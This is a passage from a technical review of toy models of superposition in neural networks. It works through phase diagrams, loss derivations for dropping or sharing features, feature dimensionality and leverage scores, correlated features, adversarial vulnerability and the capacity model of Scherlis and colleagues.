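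These totals leave out inputs with three or more active features, which are less than 1% of all inputs at this density. As p rises, inputs with several active features become more common and the advantage of sharing shrinks, until dropping features gives a lower loss. For two features in one dimension, a closed formula gives the density at which this happens.

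## The sharp boundaries between dropping, sharing and separating a feature

In the trained networks described so far, features seemed to switch abruptly between having no stored direction, sharing a dimension and having their own. With twenty features changing at once, it is hard to tell what makes any one of them switch, so Elhage and colleagues studied the smallest network in which all three outcomes are possible.

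### Two features and one dimension

This network has two features and one hidden dimension, so W is two numbers, W_1 and W_2. The first feature has importance 1. The second, which the paper calls the extra feature, has an importance I between 0.1 and 10. Both features have the same density p, which ranges from 1 down to 0.01 (the paper's text calls p sparsity, but the values are densities). For each combination of I and p, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. They coloured each point by the length of W_2 and by whether the extra feature shares its dimension.

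The result looks like a phase diagram from physics, such as a chart of the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. At high density the network stores only the more important feature, so it drops the extra feature when I is below 1 and gives it the whole dimension when I is above 1. At low density it stores both features as an antipodal pair over a wide range of importances. This range narrows as p rises, until the three regions meet near I = 1. Redwood Research and DeepMind independently reproduced the diagram, and Redwood found that it looks quite different with other activation functions.

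Elhage and colleagues compared the trained networks with the exact losses of three fixed arrangements: W = [1, 0], which drops the extra feature, W = [0, 1], which drops the first, and W = [1, −1], which stores both. They give the loss formulas in a separate notebook. The short derivation below is an independent hand calculation.

With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the network makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Output 1 is then ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and output 2 is ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If x_1 is the larger value, output 1 is too low by x_2, and output 2 is zero when it should be x_2. Both errors therefore equal the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the loss is

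L_share = p²(1 + I)/6

With W = [1, 0], the network reproduces feature 1 perfectly and loses feature 2. If output 2 is always zero, the loss is I·p/3. With the best bias, it falls to the variance:

L_drop = I(p/3 − p²/4)

Setting the two losses equal and dividing by p gives the density at which they cross, for I of at most 1:

p = 4I/(2 + 5I)

At I = 1 the crossing is at p = 4/7, where both losses are 16/147, or about 0.109. If I is greater than 1, the alternative to sharing is dropping the first feature, and the crossing is at p = 4/(5 + 2I). This is the same formula with 1/I in place of I, so an extra feature ten times as important as the first has the same boundary as one a tenth as important.

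| Importance of the less important feature, relative to the other | Sharing has the lower loss below this density | The same without any bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

A feature with a tenth of the other's importance is worth storing only if it is active in fewer than about one in six inputs. Sharing avoids the small loss on the minor feature but adds errors on the major one, which count ten times as much. Those errors shrink with p², while the saving shrinks only with p, so at a low enough density sharing gives the lower loss for any importance above zero.

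The bias matters most when the features are equally important. Without it, dropping a feature adds so much loss that sharing is better at every density below 1.

The location of the boundary also depends on the values that features take. Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for two equally important features that are either 0 or 1. An antipodal pair cancels completely when both features are active, so sharing gives an expected loss of 2p², while dropping one feature and returning zero for it gives p. These are equal at p = 1/2. Shi and colleagues caution that a decoder that returns the dropped feature's average would do better than one that returns zero. With that decoder, the loss from dropping is p − p² and the crossing moves to 1/3, well below the 4/7 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The diagram's overall shape is therefore more informative than the position of any line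 on it.

### What "first-order" means here

For fixed weights, the loss is a smooth function of the density p. The boundaries are sharp because the best achievable loss is the smallest of several such functions, and which one is smallest changes at particular densities. Suppose the extra feature has importance 0.5. As p rises from zero, the antipodal pair has the lower loss until p = 4/9, where both losses are 0.049. Beyond that point, dropping the extra feature gives the lower loss. The best achievable loss is continuous at the crossing, but its slope falls from 0.22 to 0.06, and the best value of W_2 jumps from −1 to 0.

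Physicists call a transition first-order when the first derivative of the free energy is discontinuous, as it is when water boils. Elhage and colleagues use the term for the same kind of discontinuity in the derivative of the loss, which they could confirm analytically because they had formulas for both curves. They found a second example in the network with five features and two dimensions. When they made one feature rarer than the others, the pentagon stretched, then gave way to two antipodal pairs with the rare feature dropped at the point where the losses of the two geometries cross.

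Elhage and colleagues say explicitly that by "phase change" they mean only a discontinuous change. In physics, a phase transition at a given temperature is, strictly, a discontinuity that appears only as the number of particles goes to infinity, because random fluctuations smooth it out in a finite system. The toy model can have a perfectly sharp change with only two weights because the diagram records the weights with the lowest loss, and the position of a minimum can jump even in a system this small.

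Related work uses "phase transition" in other senses. In compressed sensing, recovery of a sparse vector switches from almost certain to almost impossible along a line determined by the vector's sparsity and the number of measurements. The switch is sharp only in the limit of many dimensions, and fast in finite ones. Elhage and colleagues suspected a connection to their own results but could not establish one, partly because compressed sensing concerns recovery of the whole vector and their diagrams concern a single feature. Chen and colleagues use the term for changes in the most probable weights, in a Bayesian sense, as the number of training examples grows. *Emergent phases of superposition* uses it for a change that occurs as the hidden layer gets wider.

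### Three features and two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues then asked the same question of a network with one more feature and one more dimension. Features 1 and 2 have importance 1, and the extra feature, feature 3, has importance I. The network is still one dimension short, but it can arrange the features in more ways. They describe each arrangement by the input that the network sends to zero. If that input is (0, 0, 1), the network ignores feature 3. If it is (0, 1, 1), features 2 and 3 cancel when they are equally strong, so they form an antipodal pair.

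The two-feature formulas give the losses of the four candidates, assuming that stored directions have length one, pairs have no bias and dropped features have the best bias. The table was again calculated by hand.

| Arrangement | Input sent to zero | Loss | Where it is the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra feature dropped | (0, 0, 1) | I(p/3 − p²/4) | I below 1, p above 4I/(2 + 5I) |
| Extra feature paired with another | (0, 1, 1) | p²(1 + I)/6 | I below 1, p below 4I/(2 + 5I) |
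| Another feature dropped, extra feature alone | (1, 0, 0) | p/3 − p²/4 | I above 1, p above 4/7 |
| Other two paired, extra feature alone | (1, 1, 0) | p²/3 | I above 1, p below 4/7 |

For an extra feature with importance below 1, the boundary between dropping and sharing is exactly where it was with two features. An extra feature with importance above 1 has its own dimension at every density. In the smaller network, which had only one dimension, even a feature ten times as important as the other had to share once both were rare enough. The larger network's remaining dimension goes to one of the other two features if they are common, and to both as a pair if they are rare. When the features are rare enough, there is a pair on both sides of the line at I = 1, but which features form it changes abruptly there.

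This helps explain the order in which features began to share dimensions in the network with twenty features and five dimensions. A network can keep its most important features in their own dimensions as long as less important ones can share dimensions in pairs.

Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth candidate, the triangle, in which all three features share the plane at 120 degrees to each other. For three equal features with directions of length one and no biases, the triangle's loss is (3p² + p³)/8, slightly more than the p²/3 for one pair and one separate feature, so leaving it out doesn't affect the comparison of fixed weights. The omission could matter for trained networks, which can learn other lengths and biases. Elsewhere in the paper, Elhage and colleagues describe the equilateral triangle as the best strategy for three equal features. They present the two diagrams as evidence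 of real phase changes between strategies but call this a preliminary view, because networks with more features have many more possible arrangements.

### A third outcome without a bias

The fixed arrangements assume that every weight is 1, −1 or 0. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, dropped this assumption in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He solved the case of two features in one dimension for every pair of weights, leaving out the biases. The ReLU makes the calculation difficult, so he removed it by integrating only over the inputs for which the sum inside it is positive. This gave him an exact loss for each point (W_1, W_2), which he could plot as a landscape and search for minima.

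Many of the minima resemble the fixed arrangements. When both features are common and important, however, he found a different minimum, with W_1 and W_2 both close to 1/√2, or about 0.71. He called this the "confused feature" regime. The hidden number is proportional to x_1 + x_2, and the network returns (x_1 + x_2)/2 for both outputs, so the outputs don't distinguish the two features.

Averaging two features makes sense when they are dense. If they are active at 0.6 and 0.8, the network returns 0.7 for both, which is close to each value. If it stored only the first, it would return 0.6 and 0. With averaging, the sum of the two squared errors is (x_1 − x_2)²/2, which has an expected value of p/3 − p²/4 for equally important features. Dropping one feature gives an expected loss of p/3 when there is no bias. At p = 1, averaging has a quarter of the loss from dropping a feature, 0.083 against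 0.333.

The averaging loss equals the loss from dropping a feature and setting its output to the best constant. All the values are positive, so a network has to reproduce their mean as well as their variation. Without a bias, the network's only hidden dimension has to supply the mean, and the best direction for this is the one that adds the features up. A bias can supply the mean instead, so averaging then has no advantage over dropping.

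Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this solution could occur without correlated features. They had seen networks merge features before, but only features that tend to be active together.

Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, derived the same bias-free landscape for two equally important features. The best weights for the antipodal solution have squared length (3 + 5S)/(2 + 6S), which rises from 1 for extremely rare features to 1.5 as S approaches zero. The transition, where the loss of this solution crosses that of averaging, is at S ≈ 0.418, or p ≈ 0.582. That is very close to the 0.571 found above with fixed weights and a bias, because averaging has the same loss as dropping a feature with a bias, and lengthening the pair's weights lowers its loss very little at this density.

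### Why the trained diagram is blurred

The theoretical diagram has sharp boundaries, but the trained one is blurred around the point where the three outcomes meet. This may be because, in McGrath's landscapes, the best weights there move smoothly from nearly dropping a feature towards an antipodal pair as the density changes, so a trained network can end up with weights that match none of the fixed arrangements. He found that only the switch between the antipodal pair and averaging appears discontinuous.

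Something similar holds for equally important features in a network that has a bias. Suppose the weights are 0.71 and −0.71 and both outputs have a bias of p/2. Without the ReLU, this network would have a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as one that drops a feature. But some of its outputs would be negative, for example when feature 1 is absent and feature 2 is greater than p. The ReLU raises those outputs to zero, which brings them closer to the true values, so the loss is lower than that of dropping a feature at every density below 1. The improvement is small, about 4% at p = 4/7. Even so, the 4/7 in the table is the point where one fixed arrangement overtakes another, not where a freely trained network stops sharing, because a weak form of sharing still beats dropping above that density.

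This complicates an argument by Elhage and colleagues. They reason that if superposition is a phase with sharp boundaries, there must be conditions under which a network has none, and researchers might be able to push networks into those conditions. Their trained networks do show no superposition when features are dense and differ in importance. For equal features, however, the calculation above gives such conditions only at p = 1.

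A loss landscape can also have several minima at the same density. Gerraty's calculation shows that, without a bias, averaging and the antipodal pair are both minima at every density below 1, even though averaging has about nine times the loss of the pair at p = 0.1. Which one training finds depends on the starting weights. Two weights that start with the same sign tend to end up at the average, because a ridge in the loss separates them from the antipodal pair. McGrath adds that near a phase change, the best minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction than a worse one, so fewer starting points lead to it.

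The way Elhage and colleagues drew the diagram probably adds to the blur. For each point, they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the other nine. If six of the nine had stored the extra feature at length one and three had dropped it, the average length would be 0.67, although no single network had a length close to that. Discarding the worst network removes an occasional failure but not a split like this. The average would look like a gradual transition even if every network had switched abruptly. Plotting only the network with the lowest loss at each point would show how much of the blur comes from averaging, since any blur that remained could come only from weights that change smoothly.

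The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* reports the same mismatch in an independent version of the experiment. It trains bias-free networks with the importance of the second feature between 0 and 5 and also calculates the losses of the fixed arrangements. The trained diagram is noisy and matches the theoretical one only approximately.

The post also varies a penalty on the squared weights, which the 2022 diagrams leave out. The penalty works against the antipodal pair because the pair has two weights of length one rather than a single one, so the sharing region shrinks as the penalty grows. For the rarest features, the networks set both weights to zero and store nothing, because the error from losing a feature is proportional to its density, while the penalty for storing it is not. For a single feature with the loss I·p(1 − W²)²/3 and a penalty of λW², the best weight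 is zero whenever I·p is less than 1.5λ. With λ = 0.1, a feature of importance 1 disappears if it is active in fewer than 15% of inputs. Without the penalty, making features rarer always favours sharing. A replication that penalizes weights strongly can therefore show the opposite of the 2022 result at very low densities, even if its code is correct.

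## Equal features: how much of a dimension each one gets

The phase diagrams cover two or three features at a time. To see how a larger network divides its hidden space, Elhage and colleagues trained networks on uniform features, which are independent and equal in importance and density. Since no feature matters more than another, any pattern in the trained weights has to come from the geometry of that space and how rare the features are.

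### Dimensions per feature

The networks had n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. To count the stored features, Elhage and colleagues added up the squares of all the entries of W. This sum, written ‖W‖²_F, equals the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. Stored features have a length of about one, so the sum is roughly their number. Dividing the number of hidden dimensions by it gives the dimensions per feature:

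D* = m / ‖W‖²_F

As features become rarer, the network stores more of them and D* falls, but with plateaus at 1 over one range of densities and at 1/2 over a wider one. At D* = 1/2, the network stores about 60 of the 400 features as 30 antipodal pairs, one in each dimension. As long as n is much larger than m, changing n has no effect on the curve, and doubling m doubles the number of stored features.

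The plateau at 1/2 is probably so wide because antipodal pairs are the densest arrangement without positive interference. Storing more than two features per dimension requires negative biases, and the features have to become considerably rarer before doing so lowers the loss.

When equal features are always active, the network can keep any m-dimensional subspace of the inputs at the same loss, whether or not it lines up with individual features. ‖W‖²_F is still about 30, but it can be spread over all 400 features, with an average squared length of 0.075 each. The plateau at 1 therefore doesn't mean that 30 features each have their own dimension.

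Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that multiplying every weight by a constant also changes D*, although the arrangement of the directions stays the same. This matters in the toy model because features with negative biases have longer directions. The best pentagon for inputs with one active feature has directions of length 1.17, so ‖W‖²_F is 6.8 for five stored features, and D* is 0.29 instead of the 0.4 that unit-length directions would give.

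### The dimensionality of a single feature

D* is an average, so it cannot show whether all features get the same share. Elhage and colleagues therefore defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i. The denominator sums the squared overlaps between feature i's direction and every feature, including feature i itself, so it equals the sharing score from the basic experiments plus ‖W_i‖². Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves D_i unchanged. A paper published the following month calls the same quantity capacity.

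In an antipodal pair with directions of length one, each feature adds 1 to the other's denominator, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the other two features each have an overlap of −0.5 and each add 0.25, which gives 1/1.5 = 2/3. In a pentagon, the other four features add 1.5 in total, which gives 1/2.5 = 2/5.

When Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature in every trained network, the points clustered at a few fractions. Each fraction corresponds to a regular arrangement:

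| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Squared overlaps with the others | Largest positive overlap | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 0.33 | none | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | none | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | none | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.31 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. In all five arrangements, a feature's dimensionality is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them. Dropped features form another cluster at 0. Elhage and colleagues also expected a cluster at 1, but it is missing because networks trained on dense features don't line up with individual features.

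The clusters refine the earlier picture of three outcomes for a feature, because features can share dimensions in several distinct ways. Elhage and colleagues compare these to the different crystal structures of ice. In a follow-up comment, two of them reported that the shapes are often cleaner with longer training and with more features in the same space, especially at low densities.

### Why the fractions add up to m

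Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities of all features add up to about m when the features are packed efficiently. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained this in a comment that they published with the paper. His explanation uses the leverage score, a measure from numerical linear algebra of how much one vector in a collection matters to the space that the collection spans. For feature i it is

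τ_i = max over x of (W_i · x)² / Σ_j (W_j · x)²

where x ranges over all directions of length one. The ratio is the share of the total squared overlap with x that comes from feature i, and the leverage score is the largest share that any direction gives. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix, which is m if the feature directions span the whole hidden space.

If x is the feature's own direction Ŵ_i, the ratio equals D_i. The leverage score is the maximum of the ratio over all directions, so D_i cannot exceed it, and the dimensionalities add up to at most m. Zhang pointed out that when the features are spread evenly, the denominator is nearly the same for every x. The ratio is then largest in the feature's own direction, so D_i and the leverage score agree.

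Two unit vectors at 60 degrees in a plane each have a leverage score of 1, but each D_i is 1/(1 + cos² 60°) = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The D_i sum to 1.6 instead of 2 because the two features are not perpendicular.

When n is much larger than m, dimensionalities that add up to nearly m are weak evidence of regular shapes. For 400 random unit vectors in 30 dimensions, the average squared overlap between pairs is 1/30. Each denominator is then about 14.3, and the dimensionalities add up to about 28, because random directions in a space this crowded are already spread almost evenly. The clusters at particular fractions are much better evidence, since random directions would give every feature a dimensionality of about 0.07.

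### Why features form small groups

Features form small shapes such as triangles and pentagons, even though a sphere in 30 dimensions has room for far more complicated arrangements. Elhage and colleagues explain this with the Thomson problem of spreading electrons over a sphere. Many of its solutions are tegum products, which combine smaller shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, the solution for six electrons is an octahedron, which consists of three antipodal pairs at right angles.

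The solution for five points is a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. The triangle and the pair occupy perpendicular subspaces, so each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2. The five dimensionalities add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, the number of dimensions. Their average is 3/5, but there is no cluster at that value. Elhage and colleagues suggest that solutions in many dimensions may likewise combine solutions in one, two and three dimensions. Separate groups also keep many small errors from adding up in one output.

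In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that supports part of this account. It concerns the frame operator F = WWᵀ, a matrix that gives the total squared overlap of all features with any chosen direction. If the dimensionalities add up to exactly m, F stretches each feature direction by a factor λ without turning it. This is because the total can reach m only if every D_i equals its leverage score, so each feature's own direction must already be the best choice of x. Features with different values of λ must then be perpendicular, and those with the same λ form a tight frame, meaning that they fill their shared subspace evenly. With directions of length one, λ is 3/2 for a triangle, 2 for a pair and 5/2 for a pentagon, and D_i is 1/λ.

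To test the condition, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks with n = 1,024, widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities added up to approximately m in all of them, with slightly larger gaps when features were very rare. This result is informative at a width of 512, where random directions would reach only about 340, but much less informative at a width of 16, where they would come within about 2% of m.

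The theorem explains why a triangle is perpendicular to a pair, but not why one pair is perpendicular to another. All pairs have λ = 2, so a network of only pairs counts as one large group, and many other arrangements of 2m features satisfy the same condition. Ivanov and colleagues note that being a tight frame doesn't determine a group's exact shape unless the group is a simplex, such as a pair, triangle or tetrahedron. The division into small groups therefore depends on the loss, which penalizes interference from several features at once.

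Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly specific to their toy model. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the shapes. Later theory supports this caution. Shi and colleagues point out that a related model with a quadratic output function tends to form one large group where the ReLU model forms small shapes. Ivanov and colleagues verified their condition only in toy models, and attribute their clean results mainly to using the same matrix for encoding and decoding. Models with thousands of features also lose the regular structure.

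Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, study equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount, apart from the sign. The triangle and the tetrahedron are small examples, but such frames can also fill a large space as a single group. The paper proves that, for features that are either 0 or 1, the ReLU output model with a suitable bias identifies exactly which features are active when at most on the order of √m of them are. If the active features are chosen at random, nearly tight frames with small overlaps work with high probability for up to about m/log n active features. These results cover only which features are active. The toy model also has to recover their values, and the arrangement that does this with the lowest squared error may be different.

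### Features that differ or occur together

Real features are very unlikely to be uniform, so Elhage and colleagues tested how much the regular shapes depend on the features being equal. They started with five features in a pentagon, all at p = 0.05, and varied how often one of them occurred. As that feature became more common, the other four moved away and left it more space. As it became rarer, they moved closer to it, and once it was rare enough, two antipodal pairs replaced the pentagon.

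Assuming that only one feature is ever active gives a rough estimate of when this change happens. The best regular pentagon then has an error of 0.016 whichever feature is active, whereas two pairs have no error for the four stored features and an error of 1/3 for the dropped one. The pairs become better once the rare feature is less than about a fifth as common as the others. The actual switch also depends on inputs with two active features, which favour the pairs, and on the stretching of the pentagon, which lowers its error. Elhage and colleagues suggest, based on this experiment, that unequal features may distort the regular shapes, or make the network jump between them, without producing an entirely different kind of arrangement.

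Correlations between features change the arrangement more. Elhage and colleagues created correlated sets, in which all the features are active together or not at all, and anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature is active at a time. Features in an anticorrelated set tend to point in opposite directions. This does not increase the loss, because the two are never active together.

When there is room, the networks tend to represent correlated features at right angles. With less room, they place the features close together, so that the interference is positive. With less still, they merge the features into one direction that represents their sum. Merging can give a lower loss, for example when two features are always active together but have independent values. Whenever they are active, they behave like two features at p = 1, so in a single dimension without biases, outputting their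 average for both has a quarter of the loss of either an antipodal pair or dropping one feature.

In another experiment, the model represented six features, in three correlated pairs, in a plane. When the features were very rare, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As they became more common, each pair gradually merged, until the solution was equivalent to PCA. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are to some extent alternatives. PCA works better as features become more correlated, and superposition works better as they become rarer.

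In a larger network with two correlated sets, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular even though the network as a whole used superposition. Researchers might therefore be able to use simple methods such as PCA on inputs that activate only one set. Elhage and colleagues warn that this isn't enough for safety claims, which have to hold for all inputs. Correlations may also lead separately trained networks to group the same features together, so researchers could not reliably detect polysemantic neurons by looking for groupings that differ between networks.

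### Adversarial vulnerability

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that causes a large error in a network's output. Interference allows such attacks because an attacker can slightly change all the features that overlap with a target feature, and the effects add up.

The size of this effect follows from the dimensionality. Row i of WᵀW holds output i's responses to all the features, and its squared length is ‖W_i‖⁴/D_i. If W_i has length one, the best attack of size ε therefore changes the squared readout error, before the bias and the ReLU, by ε²/D_i. This change is twice as large in an antipodal pair as for a feature with its own dimension, and 2.5 times as large in a pentagon.

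Elhage and colleagues allowed adversarial attacks of up to 10% of the average length of the input vector. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, which worked badly for very rare features because the ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time and gave no gradient. They then calculated the best attack on each output directly and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension, 1/D*. They were hesitant to extend this result to real networks, since there are convincing explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

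Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with n = 100, m = 20 and 30 densities between 1 and 0.1. They added a little noise to avoid the gradient problem, then took one gradient step to increase the total reconstruction error. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped markedly where the features formed antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

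They also tested the reverse effect with adversarial training, which trains networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension at the same density and were less vulnerable to attack. Elhage and colleagues had tried this briefly in 2022 and found that only attacks of 80% of the input length eliminated superposition completely.

The toy experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability to adversarial attacks, since the researchers controlled the superposition and knew the true features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from toy models and vision transformers, a type of image-processing network. In its experiments, the sparsity and correlations of the data shaped how features were arranged, and this arrangement helped predict which attacks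 would transfer between models. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but leaves open whether it is necessary.

The evidence from larger networks is less direct and partly contradictory. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. They found that sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many rarely active directions, reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but the measure is indirect, because any other change that made the activations easier to reconstruct would have the same effect.

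Bereska and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the number of features from how evenly the activity was spread over the directions. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number in tasks with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. This contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. It is weaker evidence against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability, because a network with spare dimensions can add features without making them overlap more. The difficulty of the task may also explain part of the disagreement with Gorton and Lewis, who used ImageNet, a much harder dataset than the ones on which Bereska and colleagues saw the number of features grow most clearly.

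## October 2022: how importance and sparsity decide which features are dropped

When all features are equally important and equally frequent, it doesn't matter which ones a network drops. When they differ, using the m hidden dimensions to represent some features reduces the loss more than using them for others. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treated the dimensions as a fixed total to be divided among features and asked which division gives the lowest loss. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, which had already reproduced some of the results of Elhage and colleagues.

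Their capacity is the dimensionality D_i defined earlier, the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies. They also interpret it statistically, as the squared correlation between x_i and its readout before the bias and the ReLU, if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A feature in an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/2 because half the variance of its readout comes from its partner.

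### Capacity as a budget

Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities add up to at most m. Different weights can give the same capacities, so Scherlis and colleagues imagine finding the lowest-loss weights for each possible set of capacities. The resulting loss depends only on the capacities.

The marginal benefit of feature i is the rate at which this loss falls as the feature receives more capacity. When capacity is divided to minimize the loss, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, λ. Otherwise, moving a little capacity from a feature with a lower marginal benefit to one with a higher marginal benefit would reduce the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit stays above λ all the way up to D_i = 1, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below λ even at D_i = 0.

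This argument assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss and that every permitted division of capacity has a matrix W that produces it. Scherlis and colleagues proved that such a W exists for any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m. Whether the first assumption holds depends on the model.

Sharing also depends on how the marginal benefit of capacity changes as a feature gains more of it. Suppose two equally important features each have half a dimension. If returns diminish, moving capacity from one feature to the other helps the second less than it hurts the first, so the equal split is stable. If returns increase, the move helps the second more than it hurts the first, and the loss keeps falling until one feature has the whole dimension and the other has none. Sharing can therefore be the best strategy only when returns diminish. With constant returns, it can at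 most match giving one feature the whole dimension.

A later experiment on dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons, fits the idea of a capacity budget. Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, which ask whether the number of ones in a group of bits is odd. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 90%, their estimate of the number of features fell by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. They suggest that a feature has to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, so each feature uses more capacity and fewer fit. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how much capacity each feature used.

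### A model with an exact solution

The ReLU output model has no simple formula for its loss in terms of capacity, so Scherlis and colleagues solved a different model. Its hidden neurons square their inputs, and its task is regression, which means predicting a number, here a single one computed from all the features:

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

The coefficient v_i serves as the importance of feature i, although it scales the target rather than the error. The network squares its m hidden values, sums them and adds a bias. The features are independent and identically distributed with mean zero and variance one, so their kurtosis k is the average of x_i⁴. (In earlier formulas, k was the number of active features.)

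Multiplying out the squares turns the network's prediction into

Σ_i ‖W_i‖² x_i² + Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j) x_i x_j + b

The left-hand sum has the same form as the target. The products x_i x_j do not occur in the target, so they are pure interference. The best bias cancels the average error, and the expected loss is then

L = (k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

The two terms are again feature benefit and interference, but now the kurtosis k sets their relative weight. At k = 3 both have weight 2, and the loss is twice the squared distance between WᵀW and a diagonal matrix of the coefficients v_i. The linear network has the same kind of loss, and storing more than m features never lowers it. Above k = 3, interference has less weight than feature benefit, and letting features share dimensions can lower the loss.

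Scherlis and colleagues then rewrote the interference in terms of capacity. The squared overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to ‖W_i‖⁴(1/D_i − 1), so the loss splits into separate terms for each feature. The marginal benefit of feature i is 2(‖W_i‖²/D_i)², and if W_i has its best length, then

‖W_i‖²/D_i = (k − 1)v_i / (2 + (k − 3)D_i)

This ratio is v_i(k − 1)/2 at zero capacity and v_i at full capacity. As capacity increases, the ratio falls if k is above 3, stays constant if k = 3 and rises if k is below 3. Whether returns diminish therefore depends only on the kurtosis k.

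In this solution, Scherlis and colleagues use λ for the value of the ratio that all sharing features have in common, so the marginal benefit at the threshold is 2λ² and not λ. For k above 3, the rule is:

- If v_i(k − 1)/2 is below λ, the network ignores feature i.
- If v_i is above λ, the network gives feature i a whole dimension.
- Otherwise, feature i gets the capacity D_i = ((k − 1)v_i/λ − 2)/(k − 3).

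The capacities must add up to m, which determines λ. If k is at most 3, sharing never lowers the loss, and the m features with the largest v_i each get a whole dimension.

### Four features in two dimensions

Suppose that m = 2, k = 9 and the four coefficients are 2, 1, 1 and 0.2. A reasonable guess is that the most important feature gets its own dimension, the two equal features share the other, and the last feature is dropped. The equal features then have D_i = 1/2, and the formula for the ratio gives λ = 8/(2 + 6 × 1/2) = 1.6.

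The guess is right because the other two features fall on the correct sides of the thresholds. The coefficient 2 is above 1.6, and 0.2 × 8/2 = 0.8 is below it. The table shows the same check in terms of marginal benefit, where the threshold is 2 × 1.6² = 5.12.

| Coefficient v_i | Marginal benefit at zero capacity | Marginal benefit at full capacity | Capacity | Squared length of W_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
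| 2 | 128 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 32 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

In the dimension that the two equal features share, the network computes 0.8(x_2 − x_3)², or 0.8(x_2 + x_3)² if they point the same way. Both have the same loss in this model because the loss squares every overlap. The target for these features is x_2² + x_3², so the network underestimates each square by a fifth and adds a false term of ±1.6x_2x_3, which is zero unless both features are active.

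The loss of this arrangement is 3.52, of which 2.56 is interference. If the network stored the features with coefficients 2 and 1 separately and dropped the other two, the loss would be 8 × (1² + 0.2²) = 8.32.

Lower kurtosis reverses this result. At k = 2, the best shared arrangement has a loss of 1.37, compared with 1.04 for separate storage. At k = 3, both have a loss of 2.08, as does every other split of the dimension between the two equal features, such as 30% and 70%.

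Sparsity affects the rule only through kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed on an interval centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so k = 9 corresponds to p = 0.2 and the threshold of 3 to p = 0.6. Other distributions of active values reach the threshold at different values of p. If active values are always 1 or −1, the kurtosis is 1/p and sharing is favoured only when p is below 1/3. Features with a Gaussian distribution have a kurtosis of exactly 3 when they are always active, so any sparsity favours sharing. Features that are never zero can also exceed the threshold if they occasionally take very large values.

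Shi and colleagues caution that the kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to this model, not a general law of sparse features. The ReLU model with two equally important features confirms this. Storing both features as an antipodal pair begins to beat dropping one at p = 4/7, where features with values between 0 and 1 have a kurtosis of only about 2.1.

### What it costs to drop a feature in the ReLU model

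In the quadratic model, all features have the same distribution and differ only in their importance, v_i. In the ReLU model, features can also differ in density, so importance alone isn't enough to rank them.

The cost of dropping feature i has the same formula as in the two-feature network, but each feature now has its own density:

I_i(p_i/3 − p_i²/4)

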